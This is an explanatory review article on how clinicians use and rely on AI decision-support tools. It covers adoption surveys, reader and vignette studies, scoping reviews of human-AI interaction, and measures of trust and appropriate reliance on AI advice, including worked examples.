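# How clinicians interact with AI systems: what systematic reviews find

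## The AI tools clinicians use and the studies that examine their use

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Older systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand, such as one that triggers a warning whenever a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer systems, which are what people now usually mean by "AI" in medicine, learned from data, such as thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses or very large amounts of text. Nobody can look up the reason for a newer system's output as they could with a written rule.

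Most of these systems leave the decision to a clinician, and lawmakers increasingly require this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*). The benefit to patients therefore depends on both how often the system is right and what clinicians do with its output, so a more accurate system does not guarantee better decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the chatbot alone did better than the physicians.

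### What the clinician sees

A marked image is probably the most familiar output. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software used in German breast screening that shows a warning after the radiologist has read the mammogram, but only if the radiologist calls it unsuspicious and the software rates it highly suspicious. The warning outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist then keeps or changes the verdict. Radiologists saw this warning in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had breast cancer.

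Other programs give a number. Some give a probability, which anyone can check against outcomes: of 100 patients with a stated risk of 12%, about 12 should have the disease. Others give a score that only ranks patients. The mammography software in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, for example, rates each examination from 1 to 10, where 1 to 7 means low risk, 8 or 9 intermediate and 10 high. A low score does not rule out cancer. The researchers reviewed 46 cancers that were found between screening rounds, and 19 of them had scored 7 or less. In 12 of those 19, the reviewing radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the earlier images either.

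Clinicians receive alerts without asking for them. Strong and colleagues describe a system inside a hospital's electronic records that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its evaluators counted how often an alert led to action. Other tools go further and suggest a treatment. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed models that recommend treatments for hospital patients whose condition is getting worse. There is often no single correct answer for the clinician to check this advice against.

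Chatbots and drafting tools produce text. A doctor can type a question about a drug into OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get a written answer. An AI scribe drafts the consultation note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Strong and colleagues classify such drafting separately, as "propose-and-verify", because the clinician checks a text and takes responsibility for it rather than weighing a second opinion on a diagnosis.

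### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked US physicians in January and February 2026 which of 17 uses of AI they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share of physicians using AI as 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the better estimate of use. The comparison across years is also slightly inexact, because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 and the 2026 survey counted some incomplete questionnaires.

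Reading and writing tasks were the most common uses of AI. Some 39% of the physicians used it to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

Figures from outside the United States are lower. The publisher Elsevier, which sells clinical AI tools, surveyed 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries for its 2026 report. According to *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), 49% used AI at work, including 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians. Among the AI users, 56% used general-purpose tools frequently or always, while 34% used tools made for clinicians that often, according to *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians surveyed its members in June 2025. Of the 571 who responded,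 16% used AI in clinical practice every day and 30% never did.

All of these are self-reports from people who chose to answer. Usage logs avoid that problem, at least for a single product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an announcement from October 2026, describes an analysis of 270 million queries that about 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that diagnosis made up 13.9% of physicians' queries and treatment and management 33.1%. It also notes that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. Query counts also don't show whether clinicians followed the answers.

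### How researchers study their use

The standard experiment for diagnostic tools is the reader study. A group of clinicians interprets the same images or recordings with and without AI, and researchers compare both sets of answers with a reference standard, such as a biopsy result. Often each clinician works under both conditions, with a washout period in between to let them forget the cases. Differences in skill between clinicians then cancel out, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the AI output caused any change they see. If they also report the AI's accuracy alone, they can check whether clinicians using AI are more accurate than the AI by itself. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that directly compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of them also reported the AI's accuracy alone.

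The weak point of test-set studies is that their setting differs from routine screening. About six in every 1,000 women in the German screening study had breast cancer, so 200 ordinary mammograms would contain about one case. Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of cancers in their test sets so that they have enough cases to measure. A radiologist who expects cancer in every third image, and whose mistakes harm nobody, may well respond to an AI warning differently from one doing routine screening.

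Vignette studies replace the image with a written, hypothetical patient. They are cheap, hundreds of clinicians can take part online, and researchers can change one detail at a time, for example by showing half the participants an explanation with the advice. But whoever wrote the vignette has already decided which facts matter, and in practice deciding that is a good part of the clinician's job. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of the tools themselves on similar grounds, because these mostly use hypothetical or exam-style questions. Their own evaluation used 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

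Either kind of experiment can use a simulated AI, meaning advice that the researchers wrote or selected themselves. If a real program is right 95% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases, a participant sees one wrong recommendation on average, which gives researchers very little data on over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). With simulated advice, they can include as many errors as they need and show everyone the same ones. They can then measure how clinicians respond to an error once it occurs, but not how often errors mislead clinicians in a real hospital, because the researchers chose the error rate and a real system's mistakes may look quite different from invented ones.

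Interviews and fieldwork can show how people use AI tools, which accuracy figures do not measure. Strong and colleagues cite long-term observation of hospital specialists who check the coding of patient records. The specialists treated the AI's codes as a "rough draft" and corrected and validated them, work that a simple measure of speed would not capture. Interviews cannot establish whether decisions improved, or how common an experience is among people who were not interviewed.

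Trials in routine care come closest to answering the questions patients and hospitals have. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised women in breast screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). Randomisation makes the two groups alike in everything except how radiologists read their images, so the trial is good evidence about that change as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about how radiologists respond to advice because, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software also assigned the number of radiologists who read each examination, one for low or intermediate risk and two for high risk.

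When a tool changes how a whole team works, researchers may randomise groups instead of individual patients. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for one such trial, which tests an early-warning system that uses what nurses enter in the record.

Observational studies in routine care don't assign participants to groups, which makes them easier to run but harder to interpret. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. They seem to have used it more for easy cases, since the software classed 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After the researchers reweighted the data to even out differences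 in cases and radiologists, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical correction. The researchers tested the correction with a placebo analysis, where the true effect should be zero. The estimated effect was reassuringly small at 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

### Reviews, and why counting positive studies is not enough

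Each experiment is narrow in scope, so most general statements about clinicians and AI rest on reviews. In a systematic review, researchers set a question in advance, use a stated method to search for every relevant study, and appraise the quality of the studies they find. A scoping review involves an equally methodical search but aims to map what researchers have studied and how. It suits a young field whose studies differ too much to combine.

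Some systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of comparable studies into a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. In the simplest version, if study *i* found an effect *dᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ*, its weight is *wᵢ* = 1/*sᵢ*², and the pooled effect is the sum of all *wᵢdᵢ* divided by the sum of all *wᵢ*. When the true effect probably varies from study to study, analysts add a term for that variation to each *sᵢ*² before calculating the weights.

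A count of positive studies leaves out the size and precision of the effects. Suppose nine small studies each find that AI raises accuracy by one percentage point, and a tenth, weighted as heavily as the other nine combined, finds that AI lowers it by five. The pooled effect is a two-point loss in accuracy, even though nine of the ten studies are positive.

Counting significant results can also make similar findings look contradictory. MASAI's interim ratio of 1.2 just missed statistical significance (P = .052), while the German study's ratio of about 1.18 reached it. A count would record the first as a failure and the second as a success, although the two estimates are nearly the same. No method of counting can make up for studies that nobody published because the results were disappointing.

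### Two scoping reviews and the studies in them

Jackson and colleagues and Strong and colleagues both published scoping reviews in 2026. They overlap in subject but drew their boundaries in different places.

| | Jackson and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched | June 2013 to May 2025 | January 2015 to October 2025 |
| Records found | 10,027 | 17,463 |
| Studies included | 45 | 140 |
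| Participants | At least 30 health professionals per study | Clinicians and others, including patients; no minimum number |
| Diagnostic studies | 36 | 88 |
| Other tasks | 3 on prescribing, 3 on triage or risk, 3 on other tasks | 26 on treatment, 20 on screening or triage, 11 on administration (some studies count twice) |
| Interviews and other qualitative work | Left out | Included |

Jackson and colleagues wanted to know which features of the clinician or the technology, such as expertise or the presence of an explanation, change the result. This requires a reasonable number of participants per study, so they set a minimum of 30, though they admit that this also kept the workload manageable. They excluded 222 studies at the full-text stage for having too few participants, about five times as many as they kept.

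The remaining 45 studies mostly had doctors look at images under controlled conditions. Twenty-nine used images or video, 26 were surveys and 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings. Twelve used a simulated AI. Only two took place in real care, three used large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and three recruited nurses. Researchers measured clinicians' performance in 33 studies, their attitudes in 20 and their actions, such as accepting or rejecting advice, in 18. Just five studies measured all three, so when AI failed to help, researchers often could not tell why. Summaries and drafts, the uses that physicians report most in the adoption figures, are nearly absent from these studies, and Strong and colleagues found only 11 studies of administrative and documentation work.

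Strong and colleagues reviewed a wider range of studies. Their best-known figure, that 121 of 140 studies (86%) reported positive findings, needs careful interpretation because "positive" could mean better diagnosis, faster work or users who accepted the tool, each on whatever measure the study had chosen. Many of the studies also did not compare clinicians with and without AI. Strong and colleagues give the number that did as 86 in one passage and 87 in another, and count 76 of these as positive, so the other 45 positive reports did not rest on a direct comparison. Few studies defined success by patient outcomes, even among those on treatment, where one would most expect it (4 of 26).

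Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as a pooled estimate of effectiveness. They did not assess the included studies for risk of bias or test for publication bias, and they think the literature they collected probably over-represents positive results.

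## What "quality of interaction" means and how it is measured

Strong and colleagues counted both better diagnosis and clinicians' acceptance of a tool as positive results. A system can have one without the other, so the claim that clinicians "interact well" with AI means little without a definition of good interaction. Perivolaris, Adams-McGavin and colleagues (2024) set out to provide one in *Quality of interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence systems*. They knew of no earlier systematic review that had tried.

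They define quality of interaction as how clinicians perceive the experience before, during and after they use an AI system. This treats the system as a service and the clinician as a customer whose opinion determines whether the service was good. They expect this perception to strongly influence whether clinicians adopt AI, which is a reasonable argument for studying it, since a tool can't help patients if clinicians don't use it. They use "interaction trait" to mean any element of the encounter that affects the clinician's relation to the system, such as ease of use or trust.

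### From 17,660 records to seven categories

The team searched five databases for studies published up to June 2022 and found 17,660 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 869 papers in full. Thirty-five met their criteria, and they dropped one for poor quality. The criteria excluded studies of surgical robots, studies of systems that follow simple if-then rules, and studies whose only participants were students.

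The remaining 34 studies have little in common except that they all asked clinicians about an AI system. In one, three radiation oncologists judged a program that outlines the heart on CT scans. In another, 489 radiologists answered a survey about whatever imaging AI they used. Averaging scores from such different studies would make no sense, so Perivolaris and colleagues collected the traits each study had asked about and did not use the scores.

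This gave 210 traits, which the team copied word for word and then reduced to 90 by merging duplicates. Merging took judgement, as the team's example shows: "ease of learning", "learnability" and "impact on clinician learning" were combined as "ease of learning". But the third could just as well mean what a clinician learns about medicine from the software, and the final list keeps it as a separate entry.

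Two researchers then independently sorted the 90 traits into groups and resolved their differences in a meeting. Three others commented in rounds until they had nothing more to add, producing a final set of seven categories.

| Category | Example of a trait | Traits from the 34 studies | Traits added by interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability and user experience | Ease of learning | 21 | 1 |
| System performance | Accuracy of the results | 12 | 0 |
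| Trust and acceptance | Perceived risk of the system | 13 | 2 |
| Impact on patient care | Effect on how patient and physician interact | 11 | 1 |
| Clinician engagement and workflow | Usefulness | 23 | 4 |
| Communication and collaboration | Effect on team communication | 3 | 3 |
| Ethical and professional concerns | Beliefs about job security | 7 | 4 |

Each trait was meant to fit only one category, but time saving appears under both system performance and workflow. The list of traits is probably more useful than the boundaries between the categories.

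To check the list, the team interviewed five physicians and a computer scientist who worked or had worked at the team's own hospital network in Toronto. They raised 15 traits that the studies had missed, including dependence on AI, liability for complications and the extra work that AI can cause. All 15 fit the existing categories. The team concluded that it had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews turn up nothing new. That is a generous reading, because the fifth interview still produced three new traits and only the sixth produced none. All six participants were men, and the physicians had practised for 2.4 years on average. A nurse, or a physician with 20 years of experience, might well have raised other traits.

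Usefulness was the most common trait, appearing in 11 of the 34 studies (32.4%). Ease of use appeared in ten (29.4%), and trust, satisfaction and willingness to use in eight each (23.5%). These figures show how often researchers asked about each trait, not how much it matters to clinicians. Perivolaris and colleagues did not test whether usefulness affects a clinician's relation to a system more than other traits on the list, such as typography.

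### A popular tool whose errors get through

If quality of interaction is a perception, it can be excellent even when the software leads clinicians to miss disease. For example, radiologists might find software that reads chest X-rays fast and easy to use, trust it, and recommend it to colleagues. If the software overlooked a certain kind of small tumour, the radiologists would overlook these tumours too because they trust it.

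The seven categories include accuracy and the reduction of errors, but the underlying studies mostly asked clinicians what they believed about accuracy. A radiologist who hasn't noticed the missed tumours will believe the software is accurate and rate it accordingly. Agreement with the system's output, which is listed under trust and acceptance, would even rise with each tumour that both of them missed. Perivolaris and colleagues run into the same problem when they cite a study in which clinicians accepted over 80% of an AI's diagnoses. They use it as an example of how accurate AI may improve care, but an acceptance rate alone does not show that the diagnoses were right.

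A clinician who understands where an output came from is more likely to notice when it is unreliable, and one who can easily override it can act on that doubt. Researchers rarely asked about either trait. Going by the traits listed for each study, only six of the 34 covered whether clinicians could understand or interpret the system. Only one covered the ability to override it. That study surveyed 307 radiologists and medical students about software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy. None covered dependence on AI, which came up only in an interview. The six studies on understanding relied largely on clinicians' own impressions, so someone who had confidently misread an output would have scored well.

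One experiment comes fairly close to the imagined case. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 vignettes, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation from an AI. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after answering.

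Averaged over the three questions, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, so as a group they were sensitive to the difference. The ratings alone do not show that participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also failed to accept 112 of the 680 right ones, though in 26 of these cases they had not recorded a decision.

The questionnaire's three questions form a very good scale by the standard test, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. Alpha ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect consistency. However, the questionnaire does not measure how many errors a hospital's staff let through.

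The 50% figure should not be applied to hospitals, because the researchers chose the error rate. They also did not verify that the participants were nurses or physicians. Choudhury and colleagues point out that averages cannot show whether the same person recognised an error and then accepted it anyway. These weaknesses matter less for measurement, because the point there is only that a group can give wrong advice lower ratings and still accept it half the time.

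Clinicians' ratings of a tool don't reliably predict even whether they will use it, which is what ratings should predict best. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* (2023), a systematic review of 20 studies, includes an Austrian evaluation of a tool that predicts which hospital patients will develop delirium, a state of acute confusion. Staff rated its usefulness and ease of use rather positively and said it did not add to their workload, but they hardly used it. In another of the studies, ratings and use were both high. Physicians used an AI's suggestions for tests and treatments in 98% of the cases where it offered any, and about 95% of the physicians thought it would be useful in their work. However, that study used simulated cases, where physicians had little to lose by trying the tool.

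Perivolaris and colleagues present the seven categories as a starting point for a standardised measuring tool, which they plan to develop and validate. They cite the Clavien–Dindo classification as a model because it gave surgeons a common way to report complications after operations. They describe their sorting as subjective and say that more experts and users need to refine it. They also list as limits the small number of interviews, the restriction to English, and their use of a quality checklist designed for qualitative research on every study, including a randomised trial.

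The main difficulty is that a score for quality of interaction would depend on the clinician's opinion, whereas a Clavien–Dindo grade depends on the treatment a surgical complication required, which is in the patient's record. To validate such a score, researchers would have to show that it correlates with an outcome measured outside the questionnaire, such as adoption or safety. The 105 traits are a sensible starting point for adoption, but a tool validated against safety would need questions that the 34 studies seldom included, and probably some observation of what clinicians do.

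### Other reviews of clinicians' experience

An earlier review, *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals* (Knop, Weber and colleagues, 2022), defines "interaction" as any process of using a technology for a task, and "collaboration" as an interaction that succeeds. Since clinicians and AI systems both make mistakes, the review calls a collaboration effective when it prevents errors. The popular X-ray software would fail by this definition, because a radiologist who passes on its mistakes has not collaborated effectively, however much she likes it.

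Knop and colleagues identified nine influences on such collaboration. Four relate to the technology: the quality of its training data, its performance, its explainability, and how well its output suits the situation. The other five relate to the clinician: medical expertise, experience with technology, personality, cognitive biases and trust. The evidence for this list is slim, since only seven studies met the review's criteria, five of those were narrative reviews, and only one mentioned patient outcomes. Knop and colleagues also found no study that had tested how personality or experience with technology affects collaboration. The definition suits questions of safety better than one based on perception, but by 2022 hardly any research had applied it.

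Later reviews again examined clinicians' experience. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, October 2024) reviewed 25 studies of clinicians who used AI in their everyday work, so its evidence is closer to practice than surveys about a prototype. The three most frequent of its seven themes were clinicians' understanding of AI, their trust and confidence in it, and the value it added. On value, some clinicians thought AI improved their decisions, some said it merely confirmed what they already thought, and others found it useless.

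Understanding is therefore one of the most frequent themes in one review, while few of the studies in the other asked about it. This is probably partly because of method. Thirteen of the 25 studies were qualitative, so clinicians could raise their own concerns, and many said they did not understand the outputs or the rationale behind them. A survey about usefulness and ease of use would not have let them report this. The comparison is rough, because a theme is broader than a single trait and its frequency across studies does not show how many clinicians shared the concern. It still suggests that the traits researchers measure most are a poor guide to what worries clinicians who use AI every day.

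*Clinician interaction with artificial intelligence systems*, a review by Madan, Perivolaris and colleagues that appeared online in December 2024, comes from largely the same team and began with the same 17,660 records, so it isn't independent support for the seven categories. It included 55 studies and found six themes. *Systematic review identifies eight key themes influencing healthcare workers’ trust in AI*, an article on the health technology news site HTN, describes another review, which drew eight themes from 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024. The number of themes evidently depends a good deal on who groups the findings.

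Madan and colleagues report that most studies found high satisfaction and that clinicians generally considered the systems easy to learn and use. Satisfaction was low where outputs were inaccurate or had little practical use, so clinicians' opinions do reflect errors they can see. Agreement with a system is hard to interpret on its own. For example, cardiologists were 3.5 times more likely than geriatricians to agree with a tool that advises on anti-clotting drugs for older patients, but this doesn't show which specialty judged the advice better.

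Madan and colleagues note that their findings predate generative AI because the search ended in June 2022. The seven categories also predate it, so neither review covers today's chatbots and drafting tools.

### Measuring attitudes, actions and performance together

Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure three things in the same study: clinicians' attitudes to the AI, such as trust; their actions when they see its advice; and their performance, meaning how good the resulting decisions are. Measuring all three would show when a tool is popular but harmful. For performance, they ask for separate figures for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. The studies in their review measured attitudes, actions and performance in several ways each.

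| | Studies (of 45) | Most common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 20 | Trust (11), confidence in the AI or in the assisted decision (8), perceived usefulness or quality (7), self-reported understanding (4) |
| Actions | 18 | Agreement with the AI (8), changing a decision after seeing its advice (7), agreement with wrong advice (2) |
| Performance | 33 | Accuracy (26), area under the curve, which shows how well decisions separate patients with and without a disease (4) |

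Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, and two radiologists each agree with it 80% of the time. The first rejects only the 20 wrong answers and gets every case right. The second accepts all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones, so she gets only 60 cases right.

Real data show a similar but less extreme pattern. Campagner (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) varied in ways the agreement figures did not reflect.

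Performance figures have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how clinicians used the AI's advice. If accuracy stays the same when clinicians receive advice, they may have ignored it, or they may have followed good and bad advice alike, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. The difference matters to a hospital because encouraging more trust might help in the first case but would do harm in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by looking at what the clinicians did, and the clinicians' attitudes may help explain why they did it.

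Only five studies measured all three. Eleven studies recorded what clinicians thought of AI, or how confident they were in their own ability, before they used the tool. Several of these found that clinicians with negative attitudes tended to accept less of its advice. But Jackson and colleagues found no study that tested whether initial attitudes affected performance, so their review includes no direct test of the common assumption that more trust leads to better decisions.

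Strong and colleagues found the same preference for asking over observing. Of their 140 studies, 57 measured trust:

- 41 used self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence or willingness to use the system
- 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods
- 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI
- 6 used calibration, which checks whether trust or reliance matches how often the AI is right

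Some studies appear more than once because they combined methods. Strictly speaking, the third group measured reliance, which is behaviour, and calling it trust is confusing. Trust, confidence or willingness to use AI increased in 28 of the 57 studies, but Strong and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of well-calibrated reliance. They could not establish how far stated trust and actual reliance diverge, because the studies measured them in such different ways.

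Studies outside medicine also tend to measure trust by self-report. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a September 2026 review covering many fields, reports that 24 of 33 studies (73%) relied mainly on this method. An earlier review found a figure of 70% for studies from 2011 to 2021, so the share has barely changed despite repeated criticism. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists three reviews that object to using subjective ratings to measure reliance.

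*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review from October 2025, finds that studies in medicine still rely mostly on questionnaires, but more researchers now record behaviour, and some track radiologists' eye movements to see how they search an image. It finds no consensus on how to quantify the best level of trust, the one that would lead to the most accurate decisions. Researchers can therefore use a questionnaire to show that trust has risen from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale, but they can't tell whether 5 is too high.

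The preference for measuring users' experience is clearest in studies of documentation tools. Of the 11 studies of administrative work that Strong and colleagues found, nine included interviews, observation or written comments, and only four compared the output with a correct answer. A doctor may be satisfied with an AI scribe and still sign a note that lists the wrong dose. Neither satisfaction ratings nor time saved would reveal the error, and she may have saved more time because she checked less.

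In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task can be meaningful measures in simple scenarios, but that researchers who optimise for them miss ways AI fails to benefit patients and ways clinicians use it successfully. They call for studies in realistic settings, with measures that suit the particular kind of medical work.

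This objection is serious for treatment advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians often accepted parts of an AI's recommendation, rejected other parts or put off the decision. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record these responses, and there may be no single correct treatment to score them against. The objection is much weaker for diagnosis, where a biopsy can later show who was right.

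A tool can also help in ways that have little to do with its advice. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* includes a study of staff who used AI to improve blood sugar control in patients with diabetes. Only 14% would have recommended the system, and their main complaint was that the interventions it suggested were inadequate. They most liked that it got the team talking about what their patients needed. The researchers learned of this benefit by asking the staff, and would have missed it if they had only analyzed which recommendations were accepted or rejected.

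## Appropriate reliance: when accepting or rejecting advice is right

A trust score of 5 out of 7 may be too high for one AI system and too low for another, because the right amount of trust depends on how good the system is. This problem is older than medical AI. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on people who work with automatic machinery, where both too much trust and too little had caused trouble. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits they could have had.

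### Trust, reliance and agreement

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice. Circumstances can keep people from acting on their trust, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A nurse may trust a sepsis alert but be too busy with another patient to respond. A doctor may distrust a program but follow its advice because she trusts her own judgement even less.

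A clinician can agree with an AI without relying on it. Software may call a lesion a melanoma, but a dermatologist who had already recognised it would have made that diagnosis anyway. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Resolution is their term for how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a program is right on 95% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones, a radiologist whose trust has good resolution will trust it much less on a blurred scan. Trust can also be more or less specific. A radiologist might trust a program to find fractures but not tumours, or she might trust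 or distrust the program as a whole.

Jackson and colleagues argue that medical researchers should adopt this idea of appropriate trust and help clinicians accept advice only when it deserves trust, rather than trying to raise trust in general. Researchers have to look at clinicians' decisions to find out whether they do this.

### Measuring what clinicians do with advice

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. The switching rate is the share in which the clinician changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switching rate. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

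Some decisions are about quantities, such as the dose of a drug, and a clinician can then follow advice part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)*

If a doctor plans to give 10 mg, the AI suggests 20 mg, and she settles on 14 mg, the weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The formula is undefined if her first answer equals the advice, and it becomes unstable if the two are close. For example, moving from 19 to 21 mg after advice of 20 mg gives a weight of 2.

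The weight of advice does not show whether the change was good either. If the best dose was 20 mg, the doctor should have raised the dose further, and if it was 10 mg, she should not have changed it at all. If it was 12 mg, she went from 2 mg too low to 2 mg too high.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do depend on who was right. Participants answer, see the advice, and answer again. The researchers then use only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the participant or the AI, was right at first:

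*relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer / all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their answer / all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong*

Both rates range from 0 to 1. Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) is 1 minus the first rate, and over-reliance is 1 minus the second.

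Studies use terms inconsistently, so their figures for over-reliance may measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a rival scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although this is what Schemmer and colleagues want people to do. Ten of the 22 experiments used a third approach, which ignores the person's first answer and counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance.

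### Two clinicians with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two clinicians each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients, first alone and then with AI advice. Alone, each clinician is right in 70 cases, while the AI is right in 80.

| Before the advice | Cases | Clinician A switches | Clinician B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
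| Only the clinician right | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Clinician A ends with 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 right answers. Clinician B ends with 60 + 8 + 2 = 70, so the advice did not improve her score. Yet both accepted the AI's answer in 16 of the 30 disagreements. Across all 100 cases, both therefore have a switching rate of 16% and an agreement rate of 86%, which includes the 70 cases where they gave the same answer as the AI from the start.

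The conditional rates show the difference. A's relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, also 60%. B's rates are 40% and 20%. The change in accuracy follows directly from these rates:

*final accuracy = initial accuracy + (relative AI reliance × share of cases where only the AI is right) − ((1 − relative self-reliance) × share of cases where only the clinician is right)*

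For A, the formula gives 70 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 78. For B, the gain of 8 and the loss of 8 cancel out. The same habits can be harmless with one AI and harmful with another. If the AI were right in 27 of the 30 disagreements, B would gain about 11 answers and lose about 2. A study that reports only better accuracy could therefore be describing a good AI and a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad.

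The two rates have to be read together. Someone who accepts 30% of all advice at random will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%, which add up to 100%. A sum above 100% suggests that the person can, to some extent, tell right advice from wrong. A's rates add up to 120% and B's to 60%.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged online whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who received advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. Participants gave up right answers after wrong advice in 28% of cases and wrong answers after right advice in 30%, so they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds.

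A change to a system can also improve one rate and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an experiment outside medicine, found that people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. However, they were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

To calculate both rates, researchers need to know the clinician's first answer, which hospitals seldom record, and asking for it may change how she treats the advice. The rates also leave out cases in which the AI agrees with a clinician's mistake. For example, a doctor who has made the wrong diagnosis may stop looking for alternatives when the AI agrees with her.

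### What predicts whether clinicians accept advice

Clinicians' attitudes before they use a system are among the more consistent predictors of whether they accept its advice. Jackson and colleagues report that these attitudes guided acceptance in 10 of the 11 studies that measured them. But this count covers quite different attitudes, from trust in AI to confidence in one's own ability. Several studies inferred an attitude by comparing how clinicians treated advice from an AI and from a human, and in two of them participants accepted advice more often when told it came from a person. Their detailed results also describe fewer than ten studies in which attitudes clearly predicted acceptance, so the figure of 10 out of 11 is best read as a general tendency.

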